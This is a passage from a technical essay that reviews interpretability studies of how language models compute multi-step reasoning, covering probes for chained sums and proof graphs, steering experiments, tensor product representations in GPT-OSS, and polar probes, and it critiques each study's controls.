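*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer.) A depends on B much as "green" depends on "cold". Three solved examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out the solution in six equations. The model has to copy the two equations from the problem, work out "B = 5", repeat the equation for A, replace B with 5, and end with "A = 6". Qwen2.5-7B solved every test problem this way.

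The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems of each type, and tested it on 2,000 more. No sum appeared in both the training and test problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "2 + 3" goes with 5. The table gives the best accuracy any probe reached on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states for the problem itself, before the model had written anything. The columns group the variables by how many calculations they require.

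| Problem | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | B: 100% | A: 35.8% | – | – |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | – | A: 49.2% | B: 21.6% | – |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | – | B: 50.5% | A: 17.9% | – |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | – | B: 47.7%, C: 43.7% | A: 17.2% | – |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | – | C: 50.6% | B: 22.6% | A: 18.1% |

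Almost every value that requires a calculation first became decodable with more than 90% accuracy in the written equation that states it, such as "B = 5". The exception was C in the fourth problem, a value the model doesn't need and never writes down. On the third problem, all nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. They conclude that models calculate these values while writing the solution, not beforehand.

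The high accuracy in the written solution is unsurprising, since a model about to write "5" must encode that digit in some form. The low accuracy before the solution is more informative. For A in the third problem, five of the nine models had an accuracy of exactly 17.8%, which suggests that the probes were defaulting to the most common digit. We can therefore be fairly confident that values two or three steps away are not yet available in a simple form.

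The results for values one step away are harder to interpret. Probes decoded B in the third problem with 50.5% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, so something about B is present early. But a linear probe can do this addition itself. Suppose the hidden state encodes the two numbers x and y along separate directions, and the probe gives each digit k the score

2k(x + y) − k² = (x + y)² − (x + y − k)²

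The left side is linear in x and y, and the right side is largest when k equals x + y. Such a probe would pick the correct sum even if the model had never added the numbers, and keeping the test sums out of the training data would not prevent this. The probe would get many of the subtractions wrong, so this explanation fits moderate accuracy better than very high accuracy.

Kudo and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid calculating unnecessary values, because probes never decoded the irrelevant C well. However, before the models wrote the solution, the relevant B was only slightly easier to decode than C in Qwen2.5-7B, and slightly harder in Qwen2.5-32B (62.8% versus 64.4%). B became clearly easier to decode than C only once the model wrote B down.

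How much a model works out in advance also seems to depend on the format of the solution. In an appendix, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B the third problem with solved examples that showed fewer steps or none:

| Solution in the examples | Correct answers | B, before the solution | A, before the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equations | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| "B = 5, A = 6" | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
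| "A = 6" | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

The problems are of the same type in all three rows, but both values are easier to decode when the model has less to write. The conclusion that models calculate as they write is therefore best supported for solutions that spell out every equation.

The bottom row is the most relevant to internal reasoning. Without writing B, the model still answered 77.8% of the problems correctly, far more than it would by guessing. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote down every intermediate fact before using it, but here any intermediate result has to remain in the hidden states. Once the model had begun its answer, probes could decode B with up to 79.2% accuracy. But the model could also have added 1, 2 and 3 in a different order, without using B as a step. To test whether it used B, researchers would have to change B in the hidden states and check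 whether A changes by the same amount. Kudo and colleagues did not report an intervention for this format.

### Swapping the written steps

They did intervene on the full solutions to the third problem. Suppose the base problem is "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3", with B = 4 and A = 6, and the source problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", with B = 6 and A = 7. Four layers at a time, they replaced the hidden states for one equation with the corresponding states from the source. They kept the text of the base solution fixed up to the digit they were studying and measured how often the model produced the source's digit. The main results come from testing Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems.

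Each digit depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the necessary information. For the value of B, this was the equation "B = 1 + 3" just before it, and for the 4 in "A = 2 + 4", it was "B = 4". Swapping the earlier equation "B = 1 + 3" had no strong effect on this 4, so the model seems to take the result from its own text instead of doing the sum again. The final answer depended heavily on the last part of the solution and very little on the original problem.

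This is good evidence that the steps depend on each other in the right order, and Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written solution faithfully reflects how the model gets its answer. The evidence that the original problem matters little is weaker. Swapping only the problem's second equation changes B to 6 but leaves the other equation as "A = 2 + B", so a model that worked out A at this point should answer 8. The experiment counts only 7 as a success, so a low success rate was partly a result of the test's design. They also measured how often the answer stayed the same, which detects a change to 8 but doesn't distinguish it from a random error.

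The test on B avoids this problem, because both of the numbers that determine B are in the equation being swapped. Swapping that equation in the original problem had almost no effect on the value Qwen2.5-7B wrote for B, and a weak effect in the models from other families. However, the solution had just repeated the equation, and the experimenters didn't change that copy. The result shows that the model relies on the repeated copy when it has both, but it may still have calculated something from the original.

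Replacing the states for "B = 4" with those for "B = 6" also doesn't separate the value of the variable B from the digit printed after the equals sign, because a full swap transfers both. Kudo and colleagues mention this as a limitation. When Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong digit for B, a probe had often identified the correct one at an earlier token, so the model can have the right value in decodable form and still not use it.

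### Depth, distance and adjacency in a proof

Each chained sum has a single path to the answer, whereas a proof can use one fact in several places and combine separate lines of argument. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to recover such structure, using attention weights instead of hidden states. The probe first identified the statements a solution needs, then their positions in a tree of reasoning steps. It worked to some extent for LLaMA-7B on the ProofWriter dataset, but the researchers kept only proofs with at most one step, so none had an intermediate conclusion.

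The causal test used a different model and task. A GPT-2 was trained to find, for example, the third-smallest number in a list of 16. Removing the 10% of attention heads most selective for a number's rank sharply lowered accuracy, while removing the 40% most selective for its position in the list barely affected it. But we would expect heads that compare sizes to matter however the model solves this task, so the result doesn't show that the model follows the proposed tree.

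Zhong and colleagues study longer proofs. In their version of the Fiona argument, "Fiona is cold" is given, and five rules lead to the conclusion that she is nice:

| Statement | Follows directly from | Longest path to "nice" | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | (given) | 5 | 0 |
| Fiona is green | cold | 4 | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 3 | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 2 | 3 |
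| Fiona is red | smart | 1 | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 0 | 5 |

The depth of a statement v is the largest L in the proof minus L(v), where L(v) is the number of links on the longest path from v to the final conclusion. The distance between two statements is the length of the longest path from one to the other, and is undefined if there is no path. Two statements are adjacent if one follows directly from the other. "Green" and "nice" are adjacent because, by the last rule, people who are green and red are nice. Their distance is 4, however, because whether Fiona is red also depends on whether she is green, by way of "young" and "smart". The shortest path has a length of 1 and would leave out this dependence.

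Depth measures how close a statement is to the end of the proof, which can differ from how much work it takes to derive. If the last rule also required Fiona to be kind, and the premises stated that she is, "Fiona is kind" would have a depth of 4 even though it doesn't have to be derived. Distance adds little to depth in a proof like this one, because each distance is the difference between two depths. A distance can differ from that only when a proof has separate branches.

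Adjacency comes closest to what we mean by one step depending on another, but much of it also follows from depth. In the Fiona proof, seven pairs of statements are adjacent, and five of them are one level apart. Someone who knew only the depths could guess that all pairs one level apart are adjacent and would find those five without a single false alarm. The same guess works well on the paper's test set:

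| Difference in depth | Pairs | Adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 7.7% |

Across the whole table, 90% of the pairs that the guess calls adjacent would be adjacent, and it would find 82% of all adjacent pairs. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, would be about 0.86. A probe for adjacency could therefore score well by detecting depth alone, without any information about which statement depends on which.

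Comparing only pairs with the same difference in depth removes this shortcut. Zhong and colleagues make that comparison, but they rescale the results so that each group's worst layer is 0 and its best is 1. Their plot can therefore show where in the network adjacency becomes easier to decode, but not how well the probes decode it, since an improvement from poor to mediocre would look the same as one from poor to excellent.

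### Probing for the graph

To obtain the hidden states, Zhong and colleagues gave the model all the facts and rules of a problem, followed by one statement from its proof, such as "Fiona is red". They averaged the states of that statement's tokens into a single vector z. The depth probe computes w · z, so it reads only one direction in the space of hidden states (it has "rank one"). Its training uses pairs of statements, u and v, from the same proof, with u one level deeper, and minimises

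log(1 + exp(−(w · z_u − w · z_v)))

This error is small when the deeper statement gets the higher score. The distance probe applies a similar list of weights to |z_u − z_v|, the absolute difference between the two vectors at each position.

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the probes improved quickly in the early layers, did best near layer 25, and then declined slightly. Without the surrounding facts and rules, the results stayed low and roughly flat across layers, so the information comes mostly from a statement's context rather than its wording.

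Across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size, especially for distance. Additional training helped much less; three further-trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than the basic version. Zhong and colleagues also found the peak in the middle layers in models from other families and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GSM8K has no ready-made proof graphs, so they used GPT-5 mini to extract them from the worked solutions.

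These results are solid evidence that depth is decodable, but not that the model constructs the proof on its own. The experimenters supply each intermediate conclusion as text, and the input for these probes doesn't include the question. The model might not encode where "Fiona is red" would come in a proof until it reads that sentence. Also, only the given facts appear word for word in the premises. A model that only detects this repetition could separate most of the shallowest statements from the rest, and the baselines don't rule this out. However, repetition could not explain the correct ordering of the derived statements.

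The first version of *From Chains to DAGs* reported what looks like a step-by-step computation. Shallow statements had the smallest prediction errors in earlier layers, and deep statements had the smallest in later ones. But the probe was trained only to put statements in order, so nothing in its training keeps its scores between 0 and 5, and the plotted errors reach about 8 levels. If the scores simply become larger in later layers, they will match small depths first and large depths later, which would produce the same pattern without any change in what the model has worked out.

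That version also reports an attempt to rebuild whole graphs by linking statements with similar predicted depths and small predicted distances. In one example, the best reconstruction, at layer 22, recovered four of six links. Better predictions could make the reconstruction worse, because the procedure dropped a direct link between the given fact and the final conclusion once the probes correctly placed them far apart.

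Even if probe performance declines in the last layers, the model may still hold the information. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) uses PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, to compare ordinary probes with probes that map hidden states into hyperbolic space. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so branching trees fit easily. According to *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, a blog post by the paper's author, the hyperbolic probe's predicted distances had a correlation of 0.967 with the true distances in the last layer of a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary probe. In a standard Qwen model of the same size, the two probes did about equally well.

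Hyperbolic space has no inherent advantage here, because the PrOntoQA proofs are unbranched chains, which fit just as well on a straight line. The lengths of the DeepSeek model's hidden states vary much more in its last layer than two layers earlier. The hyperbolic probe maps every state into a ball of fixed size, so it may simply handle this variation better. Neither the paper's abstract nor the blog post describes an intervention, so the comparison is only about decodability.

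In the first version of the paper, a Qwen3 model answered 804 ProofWriter questions correctly and 230 incorrectly, and ran out of space on 862. The probes recovered the graph better on average when the model answered correctly, though the scores overlapped substantially between the groups. Harder proofs could lower both the probe scores and the model's accuracy, so this relationship could appear even if the model never used the graph.

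In the newest version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues also track the graphs as models write their solutions. For three versions of Qwen3-4B, the graphs became more recoverable before the share of correct answers rose, and versions with more recoverable graphs tended to solve more problems. But the probes also have more to read once a model has written out more of a proof, so the earlier rise in recoverability doesn't show that the internal graph produces the answer.

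### Steering toward the correct proof

To test for a causal role, Zhong and colleagues changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B while it was writing a solution:

1. Stop the model after a set number of tokens and find the places where its text mentions statements from the correct proof.
2. Apply the probes for depth, distance and adjacency to the hidden states of those mentions in layer 21, and measure how far the predictions are from the correct proof graph.
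3. Find the change to the hidden states that would reduce this error fastest.
4. Rerun the model on the text so far with this change in place, and let it continue writing.

If H stands for the selected hidden states and E for the combined error of the three probes, the change is

δ = −ε ‖H‖ ∇E / ‖∇E‖

where ε sets its size as a fraction of the size of H. Because the experimenters rerun the text, every later layer and token takes the change into account. In some settings, they stop the model and repeat the procedure several times.

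The main result comes from 121 problems the model had originally answered incorrectly. The model continued each one with three random seeds, giving 363 continuations. Without steering, 47 of them (13%) ended in a correct answer, so letting the model continue again fixes some mistakes. In three steering settings, the number rose to 63, 71 and 73, or up to 20%. Steering barely changed the results for problems the model had originally answered correctly.

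The researchers chose the settings on separate problems, so the improvement doesn't come just from picking the best of many attempts on the test set. It is still modest. If all 363 continuations were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the smallest observed about 10% of the time, and one as large as the largest about 1% of the time. These figures are rough because three continuations of the same problem are not independent.

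A more serious problem is that the experimenters need the correct proof to calculate the change. They alter only the places where the model mentions statements from that proof, which separates the relevant statements from the irrelevant ones. The direction of the change adds information about the order of the statements and which one is the final conclusion. The improvement could therefore come from information the model didn't have, and doesn't necessarily show that the model normally uses a proof graph to find its answers.

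Zhong and colleagues compare steering only with no steering. They shuffle labels to test the probes, but they do not report steering toward a shuffled graph or in random directions. The random control matters because any disturbance that makes a model reconsider a wrong answer to a true-or-false question can only improve the score. The stable results on the other problems suggest that steering does not reverse answers indiscriminately, but a correct solution may also be harder to change than a confused one.

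Steering toward a shuffled graph would test whether the correct order matters, since it would alter the same statements by the same amount as steering toward the correct graph. Steering toward a coherent but incorrect graph would be a stricter test. In the two versions of the short Fiona argument, "green" depends either on "cold" or directly on "kind". An experimenter could steer the model from the first graph toward the second and then change the hidden states to encode "Fiona is not cold". If the model uses the graph, it should keep the conclusion "Fiona is green", which it would otherwise have dropped. Hints about the right answer could not explain this result, because the steering would lead the model to a conclusion that its premises no longer support.

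Even with these controls, the published procedure could not separate dependence from order. It reduces the errors of all three probes together, with equal weights. Because most adjacent statements are one level apart, a change that only helped the model put its statements in the right order would also bring the predicted adjacencies closer to the correct proof. To isolate the links between statements, the experimenters would have to hold the depths fixed and change only which premises lead to which conclusions.

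## Hidden states rewritten as symbolic structures

Order also matters within a single statement. "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" contain the same symbols but support different inferences, so a model that reasons correctly has to represent which symbol is in which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Simply adding a vector for P to a vector for Q would not solve it, because both sentences would have the same hidden state. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026) tests one possible solution by replacing a language model's hidden states with the output of an equation.

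### Binding symbols to positions

The equation is a tensor product representation, a formalism that Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the paper, published in 1990. It treats a structure as a set of fillers (the symbols), each paired with a role (its position). Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r. For each pair, the product f ⊗ r is a grid containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

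Suppose P is (1, 2), Q is (3, 1), the "if" role is (1, 0) and the "then" role is (1, 1). In this table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid:

| Sentence | Product for "if" | Product for "then" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P, then Q | [1, 0; 2, 0] | [3, 3; 1, 1] | [4, 3; 3, 1] |
| If Q, then P | [3, 0; 1, 0] | [1, 1; 2, 2] | [4, 1; 3, 2] |

The left column of both sums is (4, 3), which is P plus Q, but the right columns differ. To find out what is in the "if" role, we multiply the grid by (1, −1), whose dot product with "if" is 1 and with "then" is 0. For the top sentence this gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is P. For the other sentence it gives (3, 1), which is Q. Exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

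A real hidden state is a list of numbers with no obvious grid layout. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten the grid into a list x and apply a learned transformation, Wx + b, which can stretch, rotate and shift the space. The result may look like noise but still have the grid's structure.

### Fitting the equation to a network

The researchers' method, DISCOVER (Dissecting Compositionality in Vector Representations), has four steps:

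1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each symbol in the input.
2. Record the network's hidden states for many inputs.
3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the recorded states.
4. On new inputs, replace the real states with the equation's output and measure how often the network still gives the correct answer.

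How well the equation fits a network depends heavily on the role scheme. McCoy and colleagues trained ten small recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters. When each role specified a letter's position from both ends of the list, at least 99.98% of answers were correct in every network. Counting only from the left or giving all letters the same role worked poorly. Identifying each position by its neighbouring letters also did worse than counting from both ends, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21. Having more parameters therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit.

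### Syllogisms in GPT-OSS

The researchers then applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks involving logic, arithmetic, computer code and grammar. The logic task consisted of syllogisms such as this one:

- Premises: No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters.
- Possible conclusions: All gamblers are polite agents. Some gamblers are polite agents. No gamblers are polite agents. Some gamblers are not polite agents.
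- Answer: No gamblers are polite agents.

The model had to give the first valid conclusion in a list, without writing out any reasoning. It was right 76% of the time, its lowest score on the six tasks. Because the categories are occupations, sometimes with an adjective, general knowledge helps less here than in Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms about dogs and cats.

McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. The table shows how each one describes the model's state at "painters" in the first premise:

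| Role scheme | Words in the state | What the role specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | All words so far | Nothing (all words share one role) |
| Bidirectional (self) | "painters" | Its place in the word order |
| Bidirectional (all) | All words so far | Each word's distance from the start and from "painters" |
| Task-specific (self) | "painters" | Predicate noun of the first premise |
| Task-specific (all) | All words so far | Each word's sentence and grammatical position, paired with those of "painters" |

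Under the last scheme, the state at token j is approximately

hⱼ ≈ W Σᵢ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢⱼ) + b

where i runs over all tokens up to j, and the role rᵢⱼ depends on the positions of both tokens. The researchers replaced the states of every token in the problem, at all 25 layers. They left unchanged only the fixed text before the problem and the tokens that the model writes itself.

This scheme worked best on all six tasks, and accuracy never fell more than 2.36 percentage points below the intact model's, so GPT-OSS must have kept at least 73% accuracy on syllogisms. The scheme also had more roles than any other on five of the tasks. On syllogisms, however, it had fewer than bidirectional (all) (1,772 versus 1,956), so extra parameters can't explain its advantage over that scheme there.

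The equation has terms only for the words of the problem and their grammatical positions, not for validity, an intermediate fact or which conclusion follows. It also adds up a separate contribution from each word, so it can't directly encode anything that depends on two words together, such as whether both premises end in the same noun. Solving a syllogism requires some of this information. Since accuracy hardly fell, GPT-OSS can apparently compute most of what it needs after reading the problem, when it starts to answer. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that models begin the main computation only after the question. However, the intact model may compute some of this information earlier and recompute it only when the replacement has removed the result.

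The measure also counts correct answers rather than answers that match the model's original ones. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, and similar accuracy after the replacement doesn't show that it makes the same mistakes.

### Editing one part of a structure

Because the equation is a sum, an experimenter can change one filler and keep the rest of the model's real state:

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

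In the two-dimensional example, replacing P with R = (2, 0) turns [4, 3; 3, 1] into [5, 3; 1, 1]. The "if" role now contains R, and the "then" role still contains Q. Moving a symbol works the same way, except that the role changes instead of the filler. In GPT-OSS, each state supposedly encodes all earlier words, so the researchers made the change at every affected token and layer. These are some of their results:

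| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

For example, changing 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34. The average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%, but this covers all six tasks, so it doesn't show how well the edits worked on syllogisms. In the example about gamblers, a suitable edit would change "All gamblers" to "Some gamblers", and the correct answer would then be "Some gamblers are not polite agents".

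Random damage would rarely produce a specific new answer, but an edit might succeed just by changing a word's position in the sequence. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" in front of "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place. The moves differ grammatically, though, because "librarian" is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the second.

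Edits designed for the right sentence structure succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, while edits designed for the other structure succeeded at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases like these and 0% to 61% of the time with relative clauses. Edits for the wrong structure are a better control than random directions because they move the same word by the same number of places. The experiment covered only two grammatical tasks, but it shows that in those tasks the edits depend on more than word order.

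These edits are good evidence about how GPT-OSS stores the statements it reasons from, but they provide little evidence about how it draws a conclusion. Changing a premise in the hidden states should have the same effect as changing it in the prompt, and any model that solves the problem must respond to its premises. In the Fiona argument, this would be like replacing "kind" with another word. It would be more informative to change the derived fact "Fiona is cold" and leave the premises alone.

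### Relations as distances and directions

A different method, the polar probe, looks for relations between entities that a text may describe in separate sentences. It maps the hidden states of two entities, hᵢ and hⱼ, into a smaller space with a learned matrix B and takes the difference:

δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of δ indicates how closely the entities are related, and its direction indicates the type of relation. The probe learns a typical direction p for each type. The method comes from research on grammar. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distance alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Swapping the two entities reverses δ, so its direction distinguishes the sentences.

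In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) applied the probe to descriptions of ordered variables, spatial layouts, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. A description might begin "x is greater than z. z is less than y." They shuffled the sentences, then added a question that listed all the entities in a fixed order and probed the states there, so the probe couldn't recover the structure from how close the entities were in the text.

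In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80. For relation types, it was between 0.50 and 0.70. Both were near zero in a network with random weights. The scores dropped considerably when the entities' names were not in the probe's training data, but stayed well above the random baseline. They also fell as the number of entities grew.

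Unlike the equation for GPT-OSS, these distances include information that no single sentence states, because the probe also has to place entities that never occur in the same sentence. This may partly be because the model makes two entities' states more similar whenever a sentence mentions both, which would also bring entities linked by a chain of sentences fairly close together. But that would not explain why the same relation tends to have the same direction.

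To test whether the model uses these directions, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" and steered the hidden state of the correct answer:

h ← h + αsB⁺p

Here B⁺ (the pseudoinverse of B) converts the direction p back into a change in the hidden state, α sets the strength, and s is +1 or −1. Steering shifted the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. This is causal evidence that the directions affect the model's answers, but it is less specific than the edits to GPT-OSS, which had to produce a particular new answer. A closer equivalent would be to move x past y in the hidden states and check whether the model's answers fit the new order.

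The polar code suits an unbranched order, but it doesn't suit many arguments. Adding two directions gives the same result in either order, so the code would put someone's mother's father and father's mother in the same place. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't accurately represent a whole family tree. The Fiona argument poses a similar problem. "Cold" follows from "kind" and "smart" together, so "kind" and "smart" should each be one step from "cold" in the same direction. That would put them at the same point, although they are two steps apart in the proof graph.

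### Using a structure or fitting a description

A close approximation doesn't by itself show that a model uses the proposed structure, because any sufficiently accurate copy of a hidden state will preserve the model's behaviour, whichever parts of the state the model uses. McCoy and colleagues set out to show that some tensor product fits, not to identify the exact one, and they acknowledge that their equation may contain more information than the network does. For example, roles that encode positions from both ends of a list can approximate a network that encodes them only from the left.

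The edits are stronger evidence than the replacement that the model uses the symbolic structure. Unlike distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the effects of its swaps, DISCOVER trains only to match hidden states. The edits then follow from the equation without further training. DISCOVER's learned map is also linear, which matters because sufficiently flexible maps can make a network appear to implement any algorithm.

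Another possible explanation is that the equation has learned a separate vector for every combination, such as "gamblers as the subject of the second premise", with no general way of combining words and positions. McCoy and colleagues built a network that works like this and found that DISCOVER approximated it well on combinations from the training data but failed completely on new ones. They then withheld some combinations while fitting the equation to GPT-OSS. On syllogisms with two unseen combinations, accuracy was 94%, compared with 50% for a baseline that places the two unfamiliar words at random. However, these syllogisms all had the same arrangement of nouns, and the researchers also used them to tune the method. On separate test problems with larger numbers of unseen combinations, DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline in every task except arithmetic. This is the best evidence that GPT-OSS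 combines words and positions systematically.

The equation still leaves out part of the hidden state. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same kind of equation to states at the end of simple sentences. It explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to produce sentence embeddings, but for language models, including GPT-OSS, they report only that it explained over 60%. The unexplained variance could be irrelevant to the task, or it could include results the model has derived from the sentence.

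The part of a hidden state that the equation leaves out can also be noise. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. The network succeeded 71% of the time with the real states and 96% with DISCOVER's approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that language models contain an imperfect version of the symbolic structure. The result supports this for the information the separate network uses, but doesn't show that GPT-OSS uses it in the same way.

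Two different descriptions of a network's hidden states can also pass the same causal test. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Ordinary linear probes describe the board with 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. A tensor product probe instead learns a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a way to combine them. Both kinds of probe were about 99% accurate. When the researchers used either one to edit the hidden states to represent a different board, the network predicted the legal moves for the new board almost without error.

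The tensor product probe in these interventions had 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Lee and colleagues could recover the linear probes almost perfectly from a larger version, with as many dimensions for the squares as there are squares. The tensor product is therefore the more compact description, but the interventions alone would not have been a reason to prefer it.

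## Logical properties that can be read out but do not change the answer

Both descriptions of the Othello board passed a causal test. In other experiments, a probe reads a property just as accurately, but either changing that property has no effect on the output or the model's answer contradicts the probe.

### Four explanations

Suppose a probe predicts from the hidden states that "Fiona is green" follows from the premises, but the model answers "no". Or suppose the model answers "yes" and keeps that answer when we push its hidden state against the probe's direction. There are at least four possible explanations:

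| Explanation | What is happening | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused information | The state encodes validity, but later layers don't draw on it. | Several interventions that clearly change validity leave the answer alone. |
| Output-stage failure | Validity affects the output, but something else outweighs it, such as a general preference for "yes". | The model is less sure of "yes" when the argument is invalid, or answers correctly in another format. |
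| Confounded probe | The probe detects something that accompanied validity in its training data, such as a believable conclusion. | The probe fails on problems where the two come apart. |
| Failed intervention | The model uses validity, but the intervention missed the part it uses. | Another intervention on validity changes the answer. |

The hardest of these claims to establish is that a model does not use a property, because it requires ruling out every way the property could affect the answer. Nesting depth in the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues seemed unused until the researchers intervened on attention. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for category membership had only weak effects. However, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* notes that its causal score tests only the relation that the experimenters edited directly, so the model could be using the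 same information in another form.

### A correct probe and a wrong answer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Some come with a story that contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. To answer correctly, a model has to reason from the story instead of from what it knows about the world, much as it must to recognize that a syllogism with a false conclusion is valid.

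Researchers trained linear probes on questions where the story agrees with common sense and tested them on 80 where it doesn't. In all eight models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 47.5%. When the researchers passed the intermediate hidden states directly through the model's output layer, accuracy was only 50.0% to 58.3%, so whatever the probe reads is not yet in a form the output layer can use.

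Ding and Zhang attribute the failures to the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 26.3% of these problems when asked whether one thing caused the other, and on 98.8% when asked to choose between two arrows, labelled A and B, that pointed in opposite directions. But choosing between arrows may be easier. In the smoking story, the arrow from smoking to cancer is correct whether smoking causes cancer or prevents it, so a model could choose it from general knowledge and ignore the story.

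The probe may have had a similar advantage. Each question in the experiment has a counterpart that reverses cause and effect, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the question names the cause or the effect first. The researchers acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and they base their claim on a more controlled set of problems. This set has 24 problems of each of six kinds and tests whether the probe can distinguish direct causes from common causes and from mere correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified all of these problems correctly.

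However, the model was also correct, answering "yes" to all the direct causes and "no" to everything else. The problems that best support the probe therefore show no gap between its accuracy and the model's. When the researchers left two of the six kinds of problem out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every problem correctly.

Other checks are more favourable. Adding or removing verbs such as "causes" did not mislead the probe, and the gap appeared with all five wordings the researchers tried. But a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% accuracy on another, so at least part of what it learned was specific to the wording.

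### Erasing, swapping and copying

Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses the direction they had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, they took 30 pairs of questions that agree with common sense and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differ between each question and its reversal. They then removed one direction from the hidden state at layer 27, close to the end of the network:

| What they removed | Change in the difference between paired questions |
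|---|---|
| The direction learned from common-sense questions | −96.3% |
| A direction learned from questions with nonsense words | −31.7% |
| All linear information about the label (LEACE) | −21.6% |
| A random direction | +0.7% |

The learned direction clearly affects the output, but it is less clear that it does so by encoding the answer. If it did, LEACE should also have removed most of the difference. The direction may instead encode another property that differs between a question and its reversal, such as the order of the two variables. The gap between probe and answer occurs where the story and common sense disagree, but the test also used only questions where they agree.

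Changing the value along this direction, instead of deleting it, had almost no effect. Even a push of two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers describe this as a failure to detect an effect with a limited sample, not as proof that there is none. Measuring accuracy could also miss an effect if every problem receives the same push, because pushing all the answers toward "yes" would correct some and spoil about as many others.

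Finally, they took the 42 problems that the model got wrong and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with the one from a matching common-sense problem. This corrected 24 of the answers (57.1%), many more than copying a random state did, but random guessing on these two-way questions would get about 21 right. Copying the whole state this close to the output also copies the other problem's answer. The result shows that the answer depends on this state, as we would expect, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the right answer and failed to express it.

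### A preference for "yes"

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of an output-stage failure. It tests small Qwen models on chains of relations such as "in front of" and "behind", using pairs of logically equivalent problems presented differently. For each presentation, it splits the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a default δ, which all problems share, and a signal s, which is how far a particular problem moves the model toward the correct answer.

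For front and behind, δ was 1.58 and s was 0.63. If the two simply add up, the average preference for "yes" is

- 1.58 + 0.63 = 2.21 when the correct answer is "yes"
- 1.58 − 0.63 = 0.95 when the correct answer is "no"

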